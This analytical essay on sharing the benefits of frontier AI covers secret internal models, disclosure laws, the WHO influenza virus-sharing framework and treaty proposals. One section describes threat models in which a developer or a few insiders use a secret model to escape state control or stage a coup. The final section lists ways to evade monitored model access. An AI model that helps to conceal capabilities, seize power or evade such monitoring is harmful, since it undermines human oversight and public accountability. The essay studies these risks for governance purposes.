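A developer could use its secret model to pull further ahead. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, the computing power that a model needs to reach a given level of performance. They start from an estimate that better methods cut this computing power to a third every year. If AI systems doing research tripled this yearly gain, the computing power needed would fall to a ninth in a year. It would fall to a third, a year's normal progress, in six months.

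Suppose a competitor is six months behind when this acceleration begins, and continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress and the competitor one, so the competitor is 18 months behind. But if the competitor gets equally good AI researchers as soon as it reaches the leader's starting point, it speeds up too and remains six months behind. Those six months then make a bigger difference, because the leader's methods end up three times as efficient as the competitor's, up from 1.7 times at the start.

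No public evidence shows that any company has doubled its pace in this way. Claude's 26 per cent share would increase the pace by about a third, on the simple calculation above. Companies also need computing power to test new ideas, so more AI researchers could end up waiting for the same chips.

### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, explicitly mention internal use. The EU's AI Act can cover it too, because the Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use. The code of practice for general-purpose models explains how developers that sign it can comply. The table follows Kwon and Casper's analysis from January 2026.

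| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information about internal use | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | A general description of safety procedures |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required even for unreleased models |
| Independent checks of the summaries | None | None | Not applicable |

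Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither defines "extensive" internal use, which requires a developer to review its risk assessments. In the EU, developers have to write a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market, so regulators may learn little about a model that stays inside the company. The Act would also be hard to enforce against a company that used its model only in California.

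Another gap in the California law is that only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must submit the quarterly summaries. A start-up funded by investors rather than revenue could have one of the world's best models and be exempt. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would not deter the trading company in the example above.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous channel for their concerns and monthly updates on any investigation. It would not cover an accountant who discovered that the company was making billions from a secret model. According to Kwon and Casper, the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

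Even if developers complied fully with these laws, outsiders would learn little about the benefits they were missing. The laws cover catastrophic risks, so a developer does not have to announce that its model could design better crops or cheaper batteries. Even if the confidential summaries described such benefits, a health ministry in Nairobi would not see them. To help the ministry, legislators would need a different rule, such as a duty to publish what internal models can do in medicine.

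Voluntary disclosure can go further. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could reward such openness with access to energy and help with security. These rewards would give a developer with no customers a reason to cooperate, though it could still choose to forgo them.

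### Secret models and political power

A developer that kept a powerful enough model to itself might become hard for even its home state to control. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which the company uses AI to improve its AI, mainly through better software, so outsiders see no unusual purchases of chips. The company gains an AI workforce that works around the clock and that it can copy at will, so it can outcompete ordinary companies in almost any industry. Regulators react too slowly, and unions have little influence over a company with few human workers. If its models are also better than any government's at cyberattacks, intelligence analysis and persuasion, officials may come to depend on the company or be unable to resist it.

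The most alarming possibility is a coup. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to a new model, who gradually start using it for their own ends. Tom Davidson and other researchers have also warned of AI-enabled coups. People who seize power have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this obstacle.

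This danger depends on one group having a large lead that nobody else knows about. Competition makes such a lead difficult to keep, and the need for revenue gives companies a strong reason to release their models. Today the leading developers' models are close in quality, and Anthropic could not pay for its planned data centres for long without customers. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that companies are releasing models at an increasingly competitive pace, but expect this to change if a company believes that the first to build human-level AI will win the whole market, because it would then want to avoid helping its competitors catch up.

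The reply is convincing for the next year or two, as long as developers depend on sales and outside investors. It would be much weaker if a developer could fund itself by trading or by selling the products of its research, or if a government funded it in return for exclusive access. Competition also protects better against a coup than against hoarding. Three companies with equally good secret models might keep one another from taking over, but outsiders would still have no access to the models.

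## International agreements that trade benefits for cooperation

In 2007, Indonesia refused to hand over samples of a bird flu virus unless it could expect a share of the resulting vaccines. Vaccine makers could not easily obtain those strains elsewhere. The dispute led to an international framework under which companies and research institutions have signed more than 100 binding contracts. Several proposals would attempt a similar trade with AI, offering access or money to countries that accept safety rules. However, a developer that keeps a model to itself may need almost nothing from foreign countries.

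### Why Indonesia withheld its viruses

For about 50 years, countries had sent influenza viruses free of charge to laboratories in a World Health Organization (WHO) network. The laboratories tracked how the viruses changed and prepared the strains that companies use to make vaccines. When Indonesia found its first human cases of H5N1, a deadly form of bird flu, in July 2005, it sent specimens to network laboratories in the United States and Hong Kong.

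CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) summarises the Indonesian government's explanation. From April 2006, foreign scientists presented analyses of the viruses without asking or telling Indonesia. Under WHO guidance, the laboratories were supposed to seek permission before publishing such results or passing viruses outside the network. Late that year, a journalist confirmed that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had supplied. The government stopped sending samples in January 2007.

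The company would get the virus for free, but Indonesia would have to buy the vaccine. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, told Butler (2007), in *Q&A*, that samples became the property of laboratories in rich countries, which used them for research papers and patents. According to Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, the WHO acknowledged that people had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the suppliers' consent. Experts also expected poor countries to get very little vaccine in a pandemic.

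Indonesia's refusal to share influenza virus samples made it harder for the WHO to track the virus, refine diagnostic tests and prepare a matching vaccine. Indonesia also had an alternative to cooperating with the WHO. *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization* (Fidler, 2007) describes how it pursued a deal with a drug company that would use the samples to develop a vaccine for Indonesia.

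The other countries could not easily show that Indonesia was breaking the law. No treaty governed the influenza network, so Indonesia had no treaty obligation to share virus samples when it stopped doing so. Revised international health regulations took effect on 15 June 2007 and required countries to share "public health information" about possible emergencies. The United States argued that this covered virus samples. Indonesia replied that a sample is a physical thing, not information.

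Indonesia also relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that recognises countries' rights over their own biological resources. Fidler, a law professor, finds this argument weak because the treaty protects plants and animals that countries have conserved and cultivated, whereas the H5N1 virus had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it.

The refusal was also dangerous, including for Indonesians, whose country had recorded more deaths from the virus than any other. Project Syndicate's *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health* accused Indonesia of defying international rules and said that it had shared samples from only two of more than 135 infected people since 2005. This is hard to reconcile with Indonesian officials' account that the government sent all its specimens abroad until the end of 2006. But withholding samples was dangerous under either account, because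 a pandemic that started unnoticed in Indonesia would have killed people there first.

At first, Indonesia's refusal brought mostly promises. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccines, but the dispute continued. In May the WHO's members passed a resolution asking the director-general to set up a vaccine stockpile and propose fairer rules. The members took four more years to agree on those rules.

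### What the vaccine makers promised

All the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Countries share viruses with laboratories in the WHO's network, and a company that wants the viruses signs a contract with the WHO. The WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* describes this contract as legally binding.

The model contract that the WHO published in 2011 requires a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two of these commitments:

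- donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it produces it
- reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- license its technology for such manufacturers without royalties

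Negotiators can agree on a vaccine share between 5 and 20 per cent. Makers of other products, such as diagnostic kits, need to choose only one commitment from a similar list.

The words "as it produces it" prevent a company from filling every order from rich countries before sending anything to the WHO. If a company that makes 40 million doses a month has promised to donate 10 per cent and reserve another 10 per cent, the WHO would get 4 million free doses and could buy 4 million cheap ones every month, starting with the first batch. Rich countries already have orders in place. European Pharmaceutical Review's *GSK to supply Europe with 85mn pandemic flu vaccines* (2022) reports that the drug company GSK renewed its WHO agreement in the same year that it signed or extended contracts with the United States, the European Union and Canada.

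Companies that use the network also pay the WHO every year. According to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, this money funds both preparation for a pandemic and the response to one. Companies pay whether or not a pandemic happens, so the framework has already brought some benefit to poorer countries.

A company that refuses to sign cannot get the viruses from the network, and it normally can't get them from another company either, because a company that has signed may pass them only to others that have a contract with the WHO. Signing is also a fairly small burden, since the company owes no vaccine until there is a pandemic. The Windfall Clause is also designed to make signing easier by deferring the obligation, but a developer that declines to sign loses only some goodwill, whereas a vaccine maker loses access to a material it needs.

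This advantage weakens once the WHO has supplied the virus. The company's donations come due only later, when governments may be offering high prices for every dose. The company would still need the network if the virus changed or a new one appeared, which gives it a reason to keep its promise. It is hard to predict how strong that reason would be in the middle of a pandemic.

### What the influenza framework has and hasn't proved

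The framework's results are modest but real. The figures below come from WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*.

| Promise | Amount obtained or secured | Tested so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payments | $350 million collected | Yes |
| Pandemic vaccine | About 11% of future production | No |
| Antiviral drugs | Up to 5 million treatments | No |
| Diagnostic kits | 250,000 | No |

The payments average about $23 million a year over the framework's 15 years. They have supported laboratories, disease surveillance and regulators in 86 countries. If those countries had received all the money, each would have got an average of about $4 million over the whole period. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the framework the "only functioning" global system of its kind in public health. Huvos runs the framework and so is not a neutral judge,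 but other examples are hard to name.

Nobody knows whether the companies would deliver the vaccines, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. Covid-19 did not trigger the contracts because it is not influenza. Governments are likely to be the main threat to delivery. A country with vaccine factories might ban exports until it had vaccinated its own population, and the contracts bind the companies rather than the country. The model contract leaves the parties to agree on what happens when events outside a company's control prevent delivery. It sends disputes to binding arbitration, which could easily take longer than the worst part of a pandemic.

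Even if companies delivered every dose they owe, many people would go without vaccine. If factories made a hypothetical 4 billion doses in the first year, 11 per cent would be 440 million, enough to give one dose each to fewer than a third of the people in Africa. A country that supplied the virus would have no special claim to these doses, because the companies owe them to the WHO.

Genetic sequencing may also make the samples less valuable. Once a laboratory posts a virus's sequence online, a company may be able to develop a vaccine without a physical sample. IP-Watch's *Review of WHO pandemic flu preparedness data sequencing and other issues* (2016) warned that open databases could therefore threaten the whole arrangement. The WHO's members partly addressed this in 2019 with an amendment that also requires a contract for some indirect uses of the viruses (Center for Vaccine Ethics and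 Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022)), but a company that downloads a sequence anonymously still has no reason to sign one.

### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

Countries are now arguing over the same gap as they try to extend the idea to other diseases. The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the details of sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex. No country can sign or ratify the agreement until members finish the annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

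The agreement sets a target for manufacturers to share 20 per cent of their pandemic products as they make them, according to The Independent Panel's *Regional Self Reliance Pandemic Readiness* (2025). That is almost twice the share of vaccine that the influenza contracts have secured. An early draft split the 20 per cent equally between donations and sales at affordable prices. KEI's *Article 10 of zero draft Benefit Sharing Opens Source Dividend* (2023) pointed out that the 20 per cent in this draft was one of several options, not a requirement.

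The negotiators disagree mainly about who must sign a contract. Developed countries want people to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026. Open access lets researchers start work within hours of a new outbreak because they don't have to negotiate first. But developing countries would have to share their pathogens and sequences quickly with no guarantee of getting vaccines in return, since nobody would know which users to ask for them.

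In September, countries were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". They had not decided whether to exclude influenza (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026)). After another round of talks, they said on 13 November that they still intended to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

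In 2007, Indonesia withheld virus samples that others needed urgently. But the countries now asking for vaccines in the next pandemic cannot withhold a pathogen that does not exist yet, and when it appears, somebody may publish its sequence before they can bargain.

### The technology rule that governments abandoned

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, originally went further than the influenza framework by making the transfer of mining technology compulsory. Governments abandoned that requirement in 1994, and the United States now bypasses the treaty's mining regime.

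Vaccine makers that sign the influenza contract can choose whether to share technology. According to KEI, the contracts they negotiate generally combine donated and reserved doses. This suggests that companies would rather give up some of their product than help others make it. If a rule required technology sharing, owners would therefore have to share what they least want to, and their governments would have more reason to stay out of the agreement.

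A mining company needs less from a treaty than a vaccine maker needs from the influenza network. It needs ships, equipment, customers and legal permission, and a treaty can supply only the permission. If the company's own government issues a permit instead, other countries can object or refuse to buy the metal, but they cannot withhold anything the company needs to start digging. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if its only penalty were exclusion.

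### What the AI proposals would exchange

Proposals for AI differ in how much they offer outsiders and how they would enforce the deal. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US government offer other countries benefits in exchange for cooperation on safety. The government could pay them, give them monitored access to leading models, invite them to help test models, or protect them from attack. In return, they might accept safety rules, stop dangerous AI projects, or help keep harmful systems from spreading. The essay cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent, through which the United States helped rebuild western Europe after the Second World War and strengthened its own alliances.

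A treaty could also set the rules without a specific payment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes strict oversight of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, would form an international network with the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The paper treats incentives as one of five processes that such agreements depend on, but leaves global inequality outside its scope.

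*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the strongest penalty. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified the country's AI regulation. Belfield borrows the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency would also promote research, access and benefit-sharing.

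| | US offer of benefits | Conditional safety treaty | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives? | The US government | States and developers, by accepting oversight | Countries that export advanced chips |
| Who receives? | States that accept safety commitments | Everyone, through lower risk | States with certified regulation |
| Who verifies? | An international body or the states themselves | The network of safety institutes | An international AI agency |
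| What follows a breach? | Agreed sanctions or loss of a deposit | The institutes can pause development | No more chip imports |

Oxford's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) has a broader aim, combining the redistribution of economic gains, the transfer of technology and skills, and efforts to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. Those who hold the gains and the technology would share them, mainly with countries outside the rich world that risk being left behind. The framework's summary describes it as a toolkit of possible mechanisms and specifies no verifier or penalty, so it is better understood as a guide for negotiators than as a draft treaty.

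#### Would other countries believe the offer?

A country that gives up its own AI programme pays most of the cost at once and receives the benefits over many years. Suppose closing the programme would cost it $10 billion, and the United States offers model access worth $2 billion a year for ten years. The access is worth $20 billion if the deal lasts all ten years. But if the country thinks there is a 15 per cent chance each year that the United States will end the deal for good, the expected value of the access falls to about $9.1 billion, and the country refuses because that is less than the cost of closing its programme.

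*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the parties could place valuable resources in escrow, where a neutral party holds them until both sides have met their obligations. In the example, the United States could deposit $5 billion that the other country would receive if the access ended early. The chance of that happening over ten years is about 80 per cent, so the deposit adds about $4 billion to the offer's expected value. This brings the total to roughly $13 billion, and the country accepts. The deposit would also make the United States less likely to end the deal.

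The essay also recommends building a record of kept promises, but the recent record is not encouraging. The US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users of its newest models in June 2026, and Canada faced higher tariffs weeks after it abolished its digital tax to save trade talks. The two sides could proceed in small, reversible steps, such as suspending an AI programme instead of dismantling it. But a suspended programme falls behind while the leading developers keep improving, so the country could not return to where it started.

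These measures might all fail if one country gained an overwhelming lead. If advanced AI made the United States so rich and secure that sanctions no longer hurt it, the deposit would be trivial and it could break any promise with little consequence. The essay describes this problem as formidable and does not solve it. Countries that expect another country to gain such a lead would have to insist on receiving most of the benefits early, or on a share of control.

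The essay calls this second option "power-sharing", as distinct from benefit-sharing. Cheap access to a medical model would make a country healthier without changing its position much, whereas a right to take part in decisions about the leading models would make the country harder to abandon later. The essay argues that a country such as China might want power as well as benefits before it gave up its own most advanced work. An obvious objection is that the US government would be weakening its own position to make its promise believable.

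#### Are chips a benefit or a threat?

The Secure Chips Agreement depends less on trust, because the exporters can stop selling. Belfield points out that only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of good covered by the main nuclear export rules. He would give each chip an identity number, record who owned it, and check owners at random. One suggested check is to send a chip a coded challenge. If the chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run.

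For many countries, however, permission to import chips would not be a new benefit. A country that can already buy chips freely would have to accept new rules to keep buying them, and would still pay full price. A country too poor to buy many chips would gain little. The agreement therefore looks more like a trade restriction with an exemption than a way of sharing benefits, unless the agency's other programmes had substantial funding.

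The penalty would also take effect slowly, because a country that broke the rules could keep using the chips it had for years as they became obsolete. Belfield assumes that leading models will keep needing more computing power. He acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways to train a model across many scattered computers, would weaken the case for his proposals.

#### Whose agreement would a safety treaty need?

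The number of countries a safety treaty needs to involve depends on how much computation a model's training must use before the treaty applies. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ basic calculations. According to Belfield, training OpenAI's early model GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ calculations, and training GPT-4 took 10,000 times as many. A treaty with the highest threshold would mainly concern the few countries where companies train leading models. The lowest threshold would cover even models trained with less computation than GPT-2, so the treaty would need the cooperation of any country with a modest data centre.

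A low threshold would give poorer countries more to bargain with but would be much harder to enforce. The tests that decide whether a model may continue are also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that such evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also describe an argument that a model that can't perform the dangerous tasks in a test is probably safe, but one that can isn't necessarily dangerous. A country whose benefits depended on the result would have good grounds to dispute an unfavourable one.

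### What countries without developers can withhold

Indonesia's samples gave it leverage because they had no close substitute, others needed them soon, and the government could withhold them on its own. Few things that countries could withhold from AI developers have all three features.

#### Chip-making equipment

Equipment for making chips comes closest to being irreplaceable. The Dutch company ASML has no competitor in the most advanced machines, so a Dutch export ban would be harder to avoid than Indonesia's refusal. But developers could keep using the chips they already had. ASML would lose sales immediately and the Netherlands would risk American retaliation, so threatening a ban would make sense only to obtain something the Netherlands valued very highly.

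Taiwan is in a similar position. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes it as a key part of the AI supply chain and suggests that the United States could secure its cooperation by offering more protection and money. If Taiwan needs that protection, it cannot risk pushing too hard for other benefits. Both cases also have a distributional problem, because the places that control the scarcest technology are already rich and have little reason to use their leverage on behalf of poorer countries such as Kenya or Bolivia.

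#### Minerals

A country that produced most of the world's supply of a mineral used in AI chips could do serious damage for a short time. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and contains $50 worth of the mineral. If the mineral's price rose tenfold, the chip would cost $450 more, an increase of only 1.5 per cent. Chip makers would pay that rather than stop production, so the country could demand a great deal at first.

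The same willingness to pay would then hurt the country, because buyers could build up stocks, recycle old equipment, and pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, even if these were far more expensive. The country would lose export income during the ban and might lose customers permanently. Indonesia, by contrast, gave up no income when it withheld its virus samples, because it had not been earning anything from them.

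#### Electricity and sites

In 2024 Belfield estimated that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people uses, and the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia H100 chips. Few places can supply that much electricity, but a developer can usually negotiate with several countries, and each has a reason to offer better terms than the others.

The host country gains bargaining power once the developer has built the data centre, since nobody can move it. The host could then raise taxes or demand computing power, but other developers would notice and build elsewhere. It would do better to agree on a share before construction begins, much as the WHO gets vaccine makers to promise a share of future doses. In Belfield's example, 2 per cent of the capacity would give the host's universities and hospitals 100 megawatts and at least 200,000 chips.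 This seems a realistic demand for a country with cheap, plentiful power. Such agreements would help very few of the countries that lack reliable electricity, and the developer's home state might still control exports of the chips.

#### Markets

Countries can also refuse to let a developer sell to their citizens. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) suggest that India could lead an effort to negotiate better terms for developing countries, because it was OpenAI's second-largest market and the largest open market for technology companies. India could ask for access to leading models and help building its own.

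But a ban would hurt India's own users first, as the Delhi High Court recognised in the ChatGPT case, so a developer would doubt the threat. India could make a smaller, more believable threat, such as keeping a developer out of government contracts. Most countries' markets are too small for even this threat to work.

Wiaterek and Snoeij also call for research into regional alliances. An alliance would have a larger market than any one member, but each member could gain by making its own deal with the developer, as the news agencies in the earlier example could. Indonesia did not have this problem because it could withhold its samples without anyone else's cooperation.

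#### Signatures and loyalty

Any country can refuse to sign a safety treaty, and this could give it valuable bargaining power if a developer would move its work to a country with no rules. Suppose ten countries have enough electricity and data centres to host dangerous training runs. When nine have signed, the tenth can undermine the whole treaty by staying out, so the others should be willing to offer it a lot to sign.

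The Secure Chips Agreement would largely remove this leverage, since a country without imported chips cannot host a large training run. This may be good for safety, but exporters could then get cooperation without offering much in return. Refusing to sign would also endanger the country itself if a poorly tested AI system caused a disaster. Indonesia faced the same problem, because its citizens were the most likely to catch the virus it refused to share.

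Countries may gain more from the rivalry between the United States and China. Both want foreign governments to adopt their technology, so a country can ask each for an offer before committing to either. Dennis and colleagues note that people now associated with the Trump administration favour spreading American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a group of mostly Chinese experts led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommends a global system centred on the United Nations.

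A country's choice of supplier gives it some of the same leverage as a virus sample. Nobody else can offer that choice, and the country loses fairly little by waiting as long as both sides keep selling. It has much less leverage after it chooses, because its offices and hospitals then depend on one supplier's systems. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that this kind of competition could concentrate power in the two leading countries. That risk is a good reason for countries to ask for things a supplier cannot easily take back, such as trained engineers and computers on their own territory.

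### Would sharing spread the danger?

*Sharing the AI Windfall* acknowledges that recipients could misuse shared technology or use it to speed up their own dangerous projects. This risk would be a particular problem for a safety agreement, since a government could promise to stop such projects, collect the benefits, and continue in secret.

The usual reply is that monitored access to a model is very different from a copy of its weights, which a government could keep after breaking the agreement. A developer that runs the model itself can watch for suspicious patterns of use and end access at any time. It can also offer a model that is older, useful only for a narrow purpose such as health care, or restricted to running slowly and in limited numbers.

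The reply is mostly convincing, but monitoring isn't perfect. A hostile government could divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, use stolen accounts, or train its own model on the answers it receives. Outsiders have already gained access to one restricted model, Mythos Preview. A government that receives free medical AI can also spend the savings on a dangerous programme of its own. These are reasons to start with narrow models and small amounts, which would also let each side test whether the other keeps its promises.

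The controls that make access safer for the supplier make it less attractive to the recipient. A health ministry might not want a foreign company to see its patients' records, and ENISA had similar concerns about its own systems during the talks over Mythos. A ministry that could lose access overnight would also need to keep its old systems running. Running the model in a secure data centre inside the recipient's country, with inspectors from both sides, could protect the records better. But the model's weights would then be abroad, where the supplier would have to worry about theft or seizure.
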